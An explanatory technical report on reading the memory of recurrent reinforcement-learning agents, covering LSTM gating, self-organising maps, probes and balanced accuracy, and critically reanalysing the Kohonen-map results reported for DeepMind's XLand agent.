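# Reading the memory of recurrent reinforcement-learning agents with self-organising maps, density-based classifiers and probes

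## What does a recurrent agent remember, and what does it mean to read its memory?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment, such as an image from a simulated camera. It then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that the agent receives more reward over an episode.

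A recurrent agent's memory is a vector of numbers that it carries from each step to the next and rewrites as observations arrive. The agent learns what the numbers stand for during training, rather than having a programmer define them, and the result is hard to read. *Semantic HELM* (2023) states that humans cannot comprehend what existing agents store, and therefore proposes a memory written in ordinary language. Researchers who still want to read the numbers can do so in two broad ways. They can group similar vectors and look at what the members of each group have in common, or they can train a small classifier to predict some fact about the situation from the vector.

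### Why an agent needs a memory

A chess program receives the whole board at every move, but most agents receive less complete information. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of the video game Pong, where one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is travelling. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The environment has a full state that changes from step to step, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on that state.

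One remedy is to feed the network several recent frames at once. The Deep Q-Network, an agent for Atari games, took in the last four frames, which are enough to show how a ball is moving but leave out anything that happened earlier. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of that network with a recurrent layer and gave the network a single frame at a time. The new agent still played well in a version of Pong that blanked each frame with probability one half.

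Other tasks require agents to remember things for longer. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *DRLViz*, studied an agent that had to collect four items in a fixed order in a 3D game level with only a 90-degree view ahead. Picking up an item out of order ended the episode, so the agent had reason to remember what it had gathered and where it had passed the rest.

A smaller task of the same type is easier to reason about. An agent starts in a room, must fetch a key and must then reach one of two doors, red or blue, at the far end of a corridor. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. A light shows the colour of the right door at the first step and then goes dark. The agent's camera covers only the patch of floor ahead, and the key disappears from view once the agent has picked it up. Three facts about the situation matter here:

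- the elapsed time, a number from 1 to 100;
- the goal, which is the red door or the blue one;
- the phase, which is "looking for the key" or "carrying it to the door".

These are task variables, facts that an analyst with access to the simulator can label at every step. The camera image reveals none of them in the middle of the corridor, so an agent without memory would have to act the same way there whether or not it had the key. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) calls this confusion of different situations perceptual aliasing and gives a memory of past observations, actions or rewards as the solution.

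The memory need not be a full recording. The ideal summary of the past is the belief, which is the probability of each possible state of the environment given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, rest their study on a known result: the best achievable future reward depends on the past only through the belief. The belief also has a convenient form. The new belief follows from the old one, the last action and the new observation, and a recurrent network computes its new memory from the same kind of ingredients:

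$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the new input and $u$ is a function learned during training. This parallel is the main theoretical reason to expect task variables in a hidden state, but it does not guarantee that any particular agent has learned them.

### How an LSTM updates its memory

The most important recurrent network for this report is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed it in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) to learn from events far in the past. It uses gates, which are small learned switches that open and close access to a memory store. They report that it learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 time steps.

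An LSTM carries two vectors forward, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$. In the standard form that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out, leaving aside some optional connections, the update comes down to three lines:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The first line computes the forget gate $f_t$. It takes a weighted sum of the new input and the previous hidden state, adds a constant, and uses the function $\sigma$ to squash each result into the range from 0 to 1. The matrices $W_f$ and $R_f$ and the vector $b_f$ are learned. The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have the same form but their own weights, and $z_t$ is the new material the network might write, usually squashed to between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.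 So the second line keeps a fraction $f_t$ of the old cell state and adds a fraction $i_t$ of the new material, and the third line squashes the new cell state and outputs a fraction $o_t$ of it as the hidden state.

Suppose that one coordinate of the cell state jumps to 1 when the agent picks up the key, and that the network writes nothing more to it. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the coordinate is still about 0.61 fifty steps later. If the gate stays at 0.9, the coordinate falls to about 0.005 in the same time. A small change to one gate can therefore determine whether the memory of the key lasts or practically disappears. The slowly fading value also indicates how long ago the agent picked up the key, whether or not the agent needs to track time.

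Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of this design over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None improved on it significantly, and the forget gate was one of its two most critical parts. (The original 1997 network had no forget gate; later work added it so that the memory could reset itself.)

Longpre, Pradhan and colleagues (2016), in *A Way out of the Odyssey*, describe $h_t$ as the "fast" part of the memory, because it changes completely at every step, and $c_t$ as the "slow" part, because some of it survives from before. When the output gate for a coordinate is nearly closed, its value in $h_t$ is near zero even if its value in $c_t$ is large. An analysis that records only $h_t$ can therefore miss information that the network is storing for later.

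Not every agent uses an LSTM. The agent that Jaunet and colleagues examined uses a gated recurrent unit, a simpler kind of recurrent network, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a purely linear update can reproduce the belief, up to a final rescaling into probabilities, when the environment changes deterministically. LSTMs are still used, for instance in the agents of *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which learn to probe computer networks for weaknesses. The methods for reading a memory need only the recorded vectors, so they work with different architectures.

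### Three things called a "unit"

Claims of the form "this unit encodes the goal" are common in this literature, and the word covers three different objects.

A unit is one artificial neuron in the network, and its activation is one coordinate of the hidden state. Hausknecht and Stone looked for the image sequences that most strongly activated single LSTM units in their Pong agent. They found one unit that responded when the agent missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and a third when it bounced off a wall.

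A self-organising map is a grid of prototype vectors fitted to the agent's recorded hidden states. Each prototype, or map unit, stands for the region of states that lie closer to it than to any other prototype. The units are part of the analyst's tool, not part of the agent. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) applied such a map to DeepMind's XLand agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They call the prototypes "Kohonen Neurons" and warn that these do not correspond to single neurons of the agent.

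A direction is a weighted sum over many network units, $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots$, with one fixed weight per unit. It can carry a variable that no single unit carries. For example, an agent whose hidden state has two units might visit the states (0.9, −0.8) and (−0.5, 0.6) before it picks up a key, and (0.9, −0.3) and (−0.2, 0.7) afterwards. No cut-off on either unit alone separates the earlier states from the later ones, but the sum of the two units does, because it is 0.1 in both earlier states and 0.6 and 0.5 in the later ones. An analyst who inspected the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent had no record of whether it had picked up the key.

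### Clusters and probes

A self-organising map is an unsupervised clustering method, which means it arranges its prototypes to fit the hidden states without using labels. The analyst applies labels afterwards, by checking how often the agent was carrying the key in each region of the map. A probe, by contrast, is a classifier that is given the correct labels during training and learns to predict them from the hidden states. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024), for example, trained probes on the hidden states of two recurrent Pac-Man agents over two million time steps to predict which positions still held a pellet.

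The order matters because the methods can miss different things. Suppose the key-and-door agent's hidden state varies mostly with the agent's position and only slightly with the goal. Clustering will sort the states by position, with red-door and blue-door episodes mixed in every cluster, while a probe trained on the goal may find the shift easily. But a probe can find only what somebody thought to label, whereas clustering can show a grouping that nobody had in mind. A person still needs labels, or at least a video of the episode, to work out what that grouping is.

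### Scoring a prediction

Once the analyst has labelled the clusters, a clustering can also make predictions, which can be scored in the same way as a probe's. The obvious score is accuracy, the share of states for which the prediction is right, but it is misleading when a variable is rarely true. For example, suppose the variable is "the agent is standing in the doorway", and it is true in 200 of 10,000 states (2%) from key-and-door episodes. A rule that always predicts "false" is right 98% of the time but misses all 200 doorway states.

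Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of true cases that the classifier labels true and the share of false cases that it labels false. A classifier that always answers "false" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing on fresh data.

| Classifier | True cases right | False cases right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Area under ROC curve |
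|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 of 200 | 9,800 of 9,800 | 98% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A useful probe | 160 of 200 | 8,820 of 9,800 | 89.8% | 85% | 0.85 |

The useless rule scores higher than the probe on plain accuracy, while balanced accuracy correctly ranks the probe higher. But a high balanced accuracy on a rare variable does not mean that a positive answer is usually correct. The probe in the table labels 1,140 states as "doorway", and only 160 of them, about 14%, are doorway states.

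The last column gives the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Many classifiers return a graded score, and the analyst picks the threshold above which the answer counts as "true". For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of false cases wrongly flagged. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. For a classifier that answers only yes or no, this area equals balanced accuracy, so the last two columns agree. With graded scores, the two measures can differ because the area takes in every threshold and balanced accuracy depends on one.

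Stooke and colleagues turned elapsed time into a yes-or-no target by asking whether a state came from roughly the first half of the episode. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of uncrewed aircraft, instead uses probes that predict numerical targets directly. It rescales each target to a common spread and scores a probe by 1 minus the mean squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores about 0. The study trained its probes on 250 simulation seeds and tested them on 250 others, so that a high score could not come from recognising particular episodes.

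### Decodable, learned, used

A good score on fresh data shows that a variable is decodable, meaning that a stated classifier can predict it from the hidden state. Decodability depends on the classifier: the aircraft study takes a success to mean that a variable is linearly recoverable, and when a linear probe fails, a more flexible one might still succeed. Decodability by itself also does not show that the agent remembers the variable. When the red door is in front of the camera, a probe can predict "red door ahead" from the hidden state because the current image has just entered it.

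A probe may be able to tell the goals apart even in an agent that has learned nothing. An LSTM with random weights still mixes its inputs into its hidden state, and some of the difference between the red and blue lights at the first step may linger there for a while. To see what training changes, Lambrechts and colleagues tracked the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs as networks trained. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, without assuming a linear relation. It rose for state variables that mattered to optimal control and fell for irrelevant ones, a split there would be no reason to expect if the networks merely stored their inputs. Agents also earned more reward when their memory architecture could reach higher mutual information with the beliefs, but this correlation does not establish whether a given agent acts on a given variable.

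Testing whether the agent uses this information takes an intervention. The analyst could take the key-and-door agent on its way to the red door, shift its hidden state along the direction that separates the two goals, and watch whether it turns towards the blue one. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead of words: probes give correlational evidence that a property is encoded, and interventions test whether it has a causal role. The paper's own results depended heavily on the choice of intervention. On problems that the model had solved with this hidden reasoning, replacing the hidden states with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, while replacing them with random vectors of the same magnitude lowered it by 9.5. Much of the loss from zeroing therefore seems to come from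 giving the network an input of abnormal magnitude, and only the smaller loss is good evidence that the particular contents mattered.

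## How does a self-organising map turn hidden states into labelled regions?

A recording of a few thousand episodes contains many hidden states, each a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, too many to plot directly. A self-organising map makes these states visible by tying its prototypes to a flat grid. The analyst then colours each grid cell by how often some fact about the situation was true when the agent's hidden state mapped to that cell.

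### Fitting the map

Every map unit has a position on the grid, which never changes, and a prototype, which is a point in the same space as the hidden states. Fitting the map means moving the prototypes until they cover the data:

1. Give every map unit a starting prototype, for instance a hidden state picked at random.
2. Take one recorded hidden state and find the winning unit, the one whose prototype lies nearest to it.
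3. Move the winner's prototype part of the way towards that hidden state.
4. Move the prototypes of the winner's neighbours on the grid towards it as well, by less the further they stand from the winner.
5. Repeat with another hidden state, usually taking smaller steps as the fitting goes on.

Steps 3 and 4 come down to one formula:

$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + \eta\, w_i\,(x - m_i), \qquad w_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_i}{d_{\max}}\right)$$

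Here $x$ is the hidden state, $m_i$ is the prototype of map unit $i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $d_i$ is the grid distance between unit $i$ and the winner. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for the winner and falls linearly with distance to 0 at the radius $d_{\max}$. Other self-organising maps use different decreasing functions, often a bell curve. The linear form matches Stooke and colleagues' verbal description of the map they fitted to the XLand agent.

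Suppose four map units are in a row, one step apart, and the agent's hidden state has two numbers. The next recorded state is (0.4, 0.4), the step size is 0.5 and the radius is 2.

| Map unit | Prototype before | Squared distance to the state | Weight | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.5 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| B | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.04 | 1 | (0.4, 0.3) |
| C | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.32 | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.7) |
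| D | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0 | (0.8, 0.4) |

B wins and moves halfway to the new state. A and C are next to B on the grid, so they move a quarter of the way. D does not move, although its prototype was nearer to the state than A's or C's, because the weight depends only on distance along the grid and D is two steps from B.

K-means clustering, the most common way of grouping points around prototypes, has no grid. In its one-point-at-a-time version, the same hidden state would have moved only B. A self-organising map with a radius of 1 would do the same, so the two methods differ only in the neighbourhood. Updating the neighbours makes the map somewhat less accurate, because it moves A and C towards a state that B represents best. But it also gives neighbours on the grid similar prototypes. This one update reduced the distance between B and C from 0.72 to 0.50.

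Two similar hidden states can land in distant parts of the grid, because the flat grid has to fold to cover hidden states that vary in many dimensions. A property that appears as two separate patches on the map may therefore correspond to a single region of the agent's memory.

The method comes from theoretical work on how networks of neurons form maps. Kohonen (1982), in *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, described a simple network of adaptive elements whose responses automatically take on the same topological order as the events that cause them. *Kohonen's Network Model*, a textbook chapter, explains that in the biological version, connections between neighbouring neurons confine the reaction to a stimulus to a small "excitation zone", and the layer acts as a map if this zone shifts continuously as the stimulus changes. In data analysis, the winning unit and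 its neighbours take the place of the excitation zone.

### The XLand agent

XLand is a family of simulated 3D worlds in which two or three players move around and handle coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Stooke and colleagues built its goals from 212 elementary relations, such as the purple sphere being near the opponent. A goal has one or more options, each a set of relations that must hold at the same time. For example, "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow cube, or see the opponent" has two options, the first with two relations and the second with one. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step when at least one option is satisfied, and 0 otherwise. An agent that has satisfied its goal therefore does best to keep it satisfied until the episode ends after 900 steps, or two minutes of real time.

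At each step the agent receives a camera image of 72 by 96 pixels, its goal, its previous action and some readings about its own body, including a yes-or-no flag for whether it is holding an object. The inputs include no clock, and the part of the network that chooses actions never receives the reward.

The agent's memory is an LSTM with two layers of 256 network units each. It takes in the processed image and the body readings but not the goal. A separate network turns the goal into a vector of 256 numbers, the goal embedding. A third module, which the paper calls GOAT (for "goal attention"), brings the two together. It expands the LSTM's output to 1,024 numbers, folds them into a 32 by 32 table, and uses the goal to decide which parts of the table to read:

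$$\hat h_t^{[i]} = \mathrm{att}\big(h_t,\ [\,p_t;\ f(g_i)\,]\big)$$

In this formula, $h_t$ is the LSTM's output, $f(g_i)$ is the embedding of a goal, and att is the attention operation. The module applies attention once to the full goal, $g_0$, and once to each option, $g_1$, $g_2$ and so on. It estimates the value of each result, then mixes the results, giving most of the weight to the one with the highest estimated future reward. The agent chooses its action from this mixture. Since satisfying any one option satisfies the full goal, the full goal's estimated value should never be lower than that of any option. The agent's estimates met this condition about 90% of the time.

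The remaining symbol, $p_t$, is the output of a small module attached to the LSTM that predicts which of the relations in the goal currently hold. During training, the simulator supplied the correct answers, and the module's prediction errors were used to update the LSTM's weights as well as its own. This auxiliary loss affects how some of the results below should be interpreted.

Only the LSTM carries information from one step to the next. Stooke and colleagues kept the goal out of it so that the network could evaluate a different goal without rerunning the whole episode. They argue that this design forces the agent to separate reasoning that depends on the goal from reasoning that does not, and that it probably helps the agent cope when the goal changes halfway through an episode. The LSTM can therefore learn about the goal only indirectly. For example, if the agent has been carrying the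 purple sphere around for a minute, the images in its memory hint at its goal.

### From 180,000 states to a coloured disc

Stooke and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes on tasks that they had kept out of training. They kept each episode's activations at 60 time steps drawn at random between 1 and 900, which gave 180,000 states, about 15 steps apart on average within an episode. (The paper's main text gives the number of episodes as 30,000, but that would have produced 1.8 million states, so the appendix's figure of 3,000 fits better.) They then fitted separate maps to the LSTM's outputs, the goal embeddings and the GOAT module's outputs. The LSTM map uses only the hidden state $h_t$, so it can miss anything held in the cell state $c_t$.

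Each map has 900 units on a 30 by 30 grid, so a unit wins about 200 states on average. A simple formula bends the square grid into a disc:

$$f(x, y) = \left(x\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2},\ \ y\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2}\right)$$

The mapping leaves the middle of each side in place and pulls in the corners, so that the corner (1, 1) moves to about (0.71, 0.71), on the edge of the disc. The neighbourhood radius is 3. This must mean three steps on the grid, because the disc is only 2 across and a radius of 3 in those units would include every unit of the map. Each update therefore moves the winning unit and at most 24 neighbours, the rest of the 5 by 5 block it sits in.

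K-means clustering set the map's initial prototypes. Its own starting points came from k-means++, which spreads them out because it tends to pick points far from those already chosen. Fitting the map then took 5,000 steps, each on a batch of 100 states, so each state was used roughly three times. The learning rate fell from about 0.27 to 0.1 over these steps.

These settings give some reason to distrust the overall layout of the pictures. K-means produces prototypes in no particular order, so neighbouring units on the grid could start with prototypes at opposite ends of the cloud. A common remedy is to begin with a neighbourhood that covers much of the grid and shrink it gradually, so that the map settles its large-scale layout before its details. A radius that stays at 3 can sort the units locally but does little to arrange distant parts of the disc relative to each other. Whether a property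 fills one large region or several islands may therefore depend as much on the starting positions as on the agent.

The colours come next. For a property $p$, such as "the agent is holding an object", the colour of map unit $i$ is the share of its states in which the property is true:

$$c_{pi} = \frac{\text{states won by unit } i \text{ in which } p \text{ is true}}{\text{all states won by unit } i}$$

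On the printed discs, bright yellow marks regions where the property is true and blue marks regions where it is false. It is easy to read too much into such a picture, so Stooke and colleagues also turned the colours into a classifier. The classifier finds the winning unit for a hidden state and labels the state "true" if that unit's colour value reaches a threshold $T$. They describe this as a majority vote among the states in a cluster, but it is one only when $T$ is 0.5. For each property and module, they chose the threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy, and they counted the property as present in the module if this score reached 0.8.

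A small example shows why the threshold has to move. Suppose four map units have won 200 states each, and the property is true in 60, 30, 10 and 0 of their states, respectively. The colours are 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, and the property is true in 100 of the 800 states.

| Threshold | Units labelled "true" | True cases right | False cases right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 0 of 100 | 700 of 700 | 50% |
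| 0.30 | the first | 60 of 100 | 560 of 700 | 70% |
| 0.15 | the first two | 90 of 100 | 390 of 700 | 73% |
| 0.05 | the first three | 100 of 100 | 200 of 700 | 64% |

With a strict majority vote, the classifier would always output "false" and the map would seem to contain no information. The best threshold gives 73%, below the 80% criterion.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores inflates them very little here, because the analyst has almost no freedom in picking it. The best threshold is determined by how common the property is. Labelling one more unit "true" raises balanced accuracy exactly when the unit holds a larger share of all the true cases than of all the false ones. That happens exactly when its colour exceeds the property's overall share, which is 100 in 800, or 0.125, in the example.

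More seriously, Stooke and colleagues describe no split between the states that set the colours and the states they scored. If the same states were used for both, each state helped choose the label it was scored against. With 200 independent states per unit, this would raise the score of a meaningless property only slightly, but 60 states from one episode are far from independent. The 0.8 cut-off is also a convention. Properties below it are described in a caption in the paper as not represented "in a statistically significant manner", but comparing a score with a fixed number does not test it against chance.

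The classifier also doesn't use the grid. Shuffling the 900 fitted units into random positions would scatter the regions on the discs, but every score would stay the same because each state would still have the same winning unit. The scores therefore measure how well 900 clusters separate a property, and plain k-means with 900 prototypes could serve the same purpose. The grid helps people look at the result and follow a single episode as its hidden states move across the disc.

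### The ten properties

Stooke and colleagues labelled every state with ten yes-or-no properties. They call each of the elementary relations an "atom" and the agent's value estimate the "baseline".

| Property, as the paper names it | True when |
|---|---|
| Early in the episode | the state comes before the 30th of the 60 sampled time steps, so in roughly the first half |
| Agent is holding | the agent is holding an object |
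| High baseline | the value estimate, after rescaling, is above 7.5 |
| Rewarding state | the goal is satisfied |
| Knows it's rewarded | the goal is satisfied and the predictor is right about every relation in the active option |
| Knows entire state | the predictor is right about every relation in the goal |
| One missing atom | the goal is not satisfied, but changing one relation would satisfy it |
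| Many missing atoms | the goal is not satisfied, and no single change would be enough |
| One option | the goal has a single option |
| Many options | the goal has more than one option |

"One option" and "many options" are opposites, so a classifier for one also classifies the other, and the two scores are always equal. The two properties whose names begin with "knows" reflect the auxiliary predictor's accuracy more than knowledge in the ordinary sense.

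### Time and holding an object

The first half of the episode is clearly distinguishable from the second in the LSTM's output, as are states in which the agent is holding something from those in which it is not. Both distinctions also appear in the output of the GOAT module, but neither appears in the goal embedding. The negative result for time is a useful check on the method. The goal stays the same throughout an episode, so its embedding cannot encode the time, and a high score would have suggested a fault in the analysis.

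Stooke and colleagues infer that time and holding are probably useful for choosing actions and estimating value, since both are still present in the GOAT output. This inference is weak because the GOAT module computes its output from the LSTM's output, so anything that accounts for much of the variation in the LSTM is likely to appear in the GOAT output too, whether or not the later layers use it.

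The finding about time is better evidence of memory than the finding about holding an object. Whether the agent is holding an object is one of its inputs, so the LSTM only has to pass on a flag it received at the same step. The inputs include no clock, so an agent without memory would have to guess the time from the current image and body readings. However, the LSTM could separate early states from late ones without counting steps. An agent typically searches at the start of an episode and stands near its target at the end, so a network that represented only the difference between searching and standing would separate them fairly well.

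When DeepMind (2021) announced the work, it described these results more strongly, writing that its agents are "aware of the basics of their bodies and the passage of time" (quoted in *From DeepMind's blog, Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, 2021). This description is based on two labelled properties: a flag that the agent receives as an input, and which half of the episode it is in. The results support the much weaker claim that a classifier can predict both properties from the LSTM's output.

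### The structure of the goal

The same announcement credited the agents with understanding the high-level structure of their games. The relevant result is that the number of options in the goal is clearly visible in the goal embedding but does not carry over into the GOAT output. Stooke and colleagues suggest that any decision that depends on this number can be made within the goal embedding, without the LSTM.

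The goal embedding predictably reflects the number of options, because the embedding network receives the goal written out option by option. The size of the map makes this result even less surprising. The test set contained 1,678 pairings of a world with a game. If the agent always took the same player's role, it had at most 1,678 different goals, and an embedding that depends only on the goal had at most that many different values. With 900 map units, that is fewer than two goals per unit on average. The map is then close to a lookup table of individual goals, so any fact fixed by the goal will tend to score well, even if the network does nothing to organise it. This objection does not apply to the LSTM's map, because LSTM outputs change from step to step.

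The results for missing relations are stranger. Stooke and colleagues report that the goal embedding clearly separates states that are one relation short of reward from states that are several short. On the disc, the "many missing" states form a small island near the upper right, and a large region of "one missing" states surrounds it. But how many relations are missing depends on what is happening in the world, and in the paper's equations the embedding is a function of the goal alone. (One sentence in the appendix, according to which each relation in the embedding network is labelled "with its value", might mean that some information about the world enters too.)

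The likely explanation is that the type of goal predicts the number of missing relations. A goal with one relation is never more than one change away from reward. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 states come from single-relation goals and 3,000 from goals with several relations, and that 2,400 of those 3,000 have more than one relation missing. A classifier that labels all 3,000 "many missing" is right about all 2,400 states with more than one relation missing and about 7,000 of the other 7,600. Its balanced accuracy is 96%, although it uses no information about the current state of the world. If this is what happened in the XLand maps, the result reflects the mixture of goals in the test set and is not evidence about whether the agent keeps track of its progress.

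In the GOAT output the distinction is still present, but states with one missing relation and states with many lie in similar regions of the map. The paper interprets this as the difference mattering less by the time the network has to choose an action. A simpler explanation may be that both properties are false whenever the goal is satisfied. A map that only separated rewarding states from all others would also place the two kinds of unrewarded state in the same region.

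### The rewarding state

Stooke and colleagues particularly emphasise the finding that the agent clearly represents whether it is in a rewarding state. The policy never receives the reward, so the agent has to work out from its image and body readings whether the relations around it satisfy its goal. This seems right for the trained agent, which has no other way to detect the reward. The finding is also the most demanding of the positive results, because whether a state is rewarding depends on both the world and the goal.

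It is unclear how far the representation emerged by itself, because training supplied the relevant information in several ways. The auxiliary loss used correct answers from the simulator to teach the LSTM to support predictions of exactly those relations that appear in the goal. Whether the state is rewarding follows from these relations by simple logic, and the GOAT module receives both the predictions and the goal. The agent also had a second value estimate, used only in training, that took the last reward as an input. Another loss pulled this estimate and the agent's internal value estimate towards each other, so the internal estimate had to match a number that reflected the reward. Finally, since reward in XLand continues for as long as the goal is satisfied, any good estimate of future reward has to be higher in a rewarding state.

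This makes the finding less surprising, though it doesn't refute it. Several parts of the training pushed the network to learn this representation, so the finding is poor evidence that reinforcement learning alone would produce it. To test this, a researcher would need to fit the same map to an agent trained without the auxiliary loss and compare the scores.

An episode described by Stooke and colleagues shows that the representation can also fail. The goal required a particular arrangement of three cubes, and the agent pushed them around until, about 50 seconds into the episode, it stumbled on an arrangement that satisfied the goal. It inspected the cubes and stopped shuffling them, as if it had recognised success. Yet its internal state and value estimate suggested, in their words, that it was "still clearly not content". With a balanced accuracy of 0.8 over many states, there can be many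 such cases.

According to the paper, the related property, that the goal is satisfied and the predictor is right about the option in question, is also very well represented. This adds little, because if the predictor is usually right when the goal is satisfied, the two properties are true in nearly the same states, and a map that separates one will separate the other.

### Properties that the maps do not show

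"Knows entire state" falls below the criterion in all three modules. Stooke and colleagues take this to mean that the agent has a good but focused understanding of the world. In their view, it tracks the relations that matter for the option it is pursuing and neglects the others. This may be true, and would use limited memory efficiently, but the property they tested does not measure it directly.

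The property is true when all of the predictor's guesses are right. Suppose a goal has six relations and the predictor gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors. Each relation is then highly decodable, but all six guesses are right in only about 74% of states ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). To separate those states from the rest, the map would have to show when the predictor is making a mistake. A network that had this information could mostly have used it to avoid the mistake. At best, it might encode uncertainty, for instance when an object is out of view. The property can therefore be missing from the maps even when the agent represents every relation in its goal very well. A direct test of the "focused" reading would score each relation separately and compare those in the pursued option with the others.

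Every negative result from a self-organising map also has a more general limit. Clustering sorts states by the features that vary most, and the number of map units limits how many features can affect the sorting. A map with 900 units can divide two dimensions into 30 intervals each. If the hidden states vary substantially along ten dimensions, the same 900 units allow only about two intervals per dimension, since $2^{10}$ is already 1,024. A feature that shifts the hidden state by a tenth of its range will then almost never change the winning unit, so every unit will contain a mixture of states with and without the feature. A later layer could still extract the feature easily by taking the right weighted sum.

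The same doubt applies to whether the number of options disappears from the GOAT output. The module works through the options one at a time and returns a mixture dominated by the most promising, so the count could plausibly be lost. But the count could equally well survive as a small shift in the output, while the map groups the states by larger differences, such as time or reward. A probe trained to predict the number of options directly from the GOAT outputs could distinguish these possibilities.

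## How does one map unit become a classifier, and what does the bandwidth decide?

The scores for the XLand maps pool all 900 map units. Stooke and colleagues also asked whether a single unit can code for a property. They report a unit with a balanced accuracy above 75% for each of four properties: being early in the episode, having a high value estimate, being in a rewarding state, and having several relations missing from the goal. To turn a unit into a classifier, they estimated how often each level of its activity occurs when the property is true and when it is false. The classifier outputs "true" at the levels where the estimate for true states is higher. Both estimates depend on a bandwidth, which controls how much they smooth the data.

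The four results overlap, because rewarding states tend to have high value estimates and a state with several relations missing is never rewarding. A unit that only separated success from everything else could therefore do fairly well on three of the four properties. Holding an object is not one of the four, although it shows up clearly on the LSTM's map. It may be missing because the holding states form several separate regions. A map can label each region correctly, but a single prototype can be close to only one.

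### What is a map unit's activity?

The main text of the paper defines the single-unit classifier by this formula, in which $c_{pi}$ is the colour of unit $i$ for property $p$:

$$\bar p_{iT}(x) := c_{pi} \ge T$$

The hidden state $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so for a given unit and threshold the formula returns the same answer for every state, and its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%. Changing the formula to answer "true" only for the states that unit $i$ wins could not reach 75% for elapsed time either. A unit wins only about 200 states on average, while about 90,000 are early in the episode, so one unit would correctly label at most about 0.2% of the early states and score about 50.1%.

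The appendix gives a different classifier, which can work:

$$\hat p(x) = \text{true} \quad\text{if}\quad \hat f_1(a(x)) > \hat f_0(a(x))$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activity for hidden state $x$, $\hat f_1$ is the estimated density of that activity over states in which the property is true, and $\hat f_0$ is the estimated density over states in which it is false. Neither passage defines "activity". The appendix mentions subtracting the average activity when drawing the map for a given hidden state, which suggests that every unit has a graded activity for every state, whether or not it wins.

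Someone replicating the analysis would have to choose a definition. The obvious one is the distance from the hidden state to the unit's prototype, since the map already uses this distance to pick winners. Another candidate is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which an ordinary artificial neuron applies to its inputs and weights. The two can rank states differently. For a prototype at (0.3, 0), the state (0.3, 0.1) is a better match than (0.9, 0) by distance (0.1 against 0.6) but a worse match by inner product (0.09 against 0.27).

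Even the choice between distance and a function of distance matters. With exact densities, using the distance or its square would make no difference, because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. With estimated densities, the choice can change the result, because the same bandwidth smooths a stretched scale differently. A similarity score such as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance, adds a further problem if most states are far from the prototype. Their scores pile up just above zero, and Sheather (2004), in *Density Estimation*, warns that kernel estimates are more biased near such a boundary.

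Anyone replicating the method also has to decide how to pick the unit for each property, which of the three maps to take it from, and whether to score the classifier on the same states used to estimate the densities. Picking the best of 900 units will somewhat overstate how well that unit classifies, whatever the selection rule.

Stooke and colleagues distinguish their method from a linear probe on the grounds that the unit is found without labels. This is true of the prototype, but labels then select the unit and determine both densities. The resulting classifier can also come close to a linear one. For a prototype $m$, the squared distance is

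$$\lVert x-m\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,m\cdot x + \lVert m\rVert^2$$

If all hidden states have about the same length $\lVert x\rVert$, the distance depends only on $m\cdot x$, a weighted sum of the agent's network units. A single cut-off on the distance is then a linear probe whose weights come from clustering instead of from training on the labels.

### Equal odds and balanced accuracy

Suppose the property is true in a share $p$ of states. Hall and Kang (2005), in *Bandwidth choice for nonparametric classification*, give the rule that makes the fewest errors overall: answer "true" where

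$$p\,f_1(a) > (1-p)\,f_0(a)$$

If a property is true in 10% of states, "true" is the more likely answer only when the density for true states is more than nine times the density for false ones. The XLand classifier leaves out $p$ and compares the densities directly, which is the same as setting $p$ to one half and assuming that true and false are equally common.

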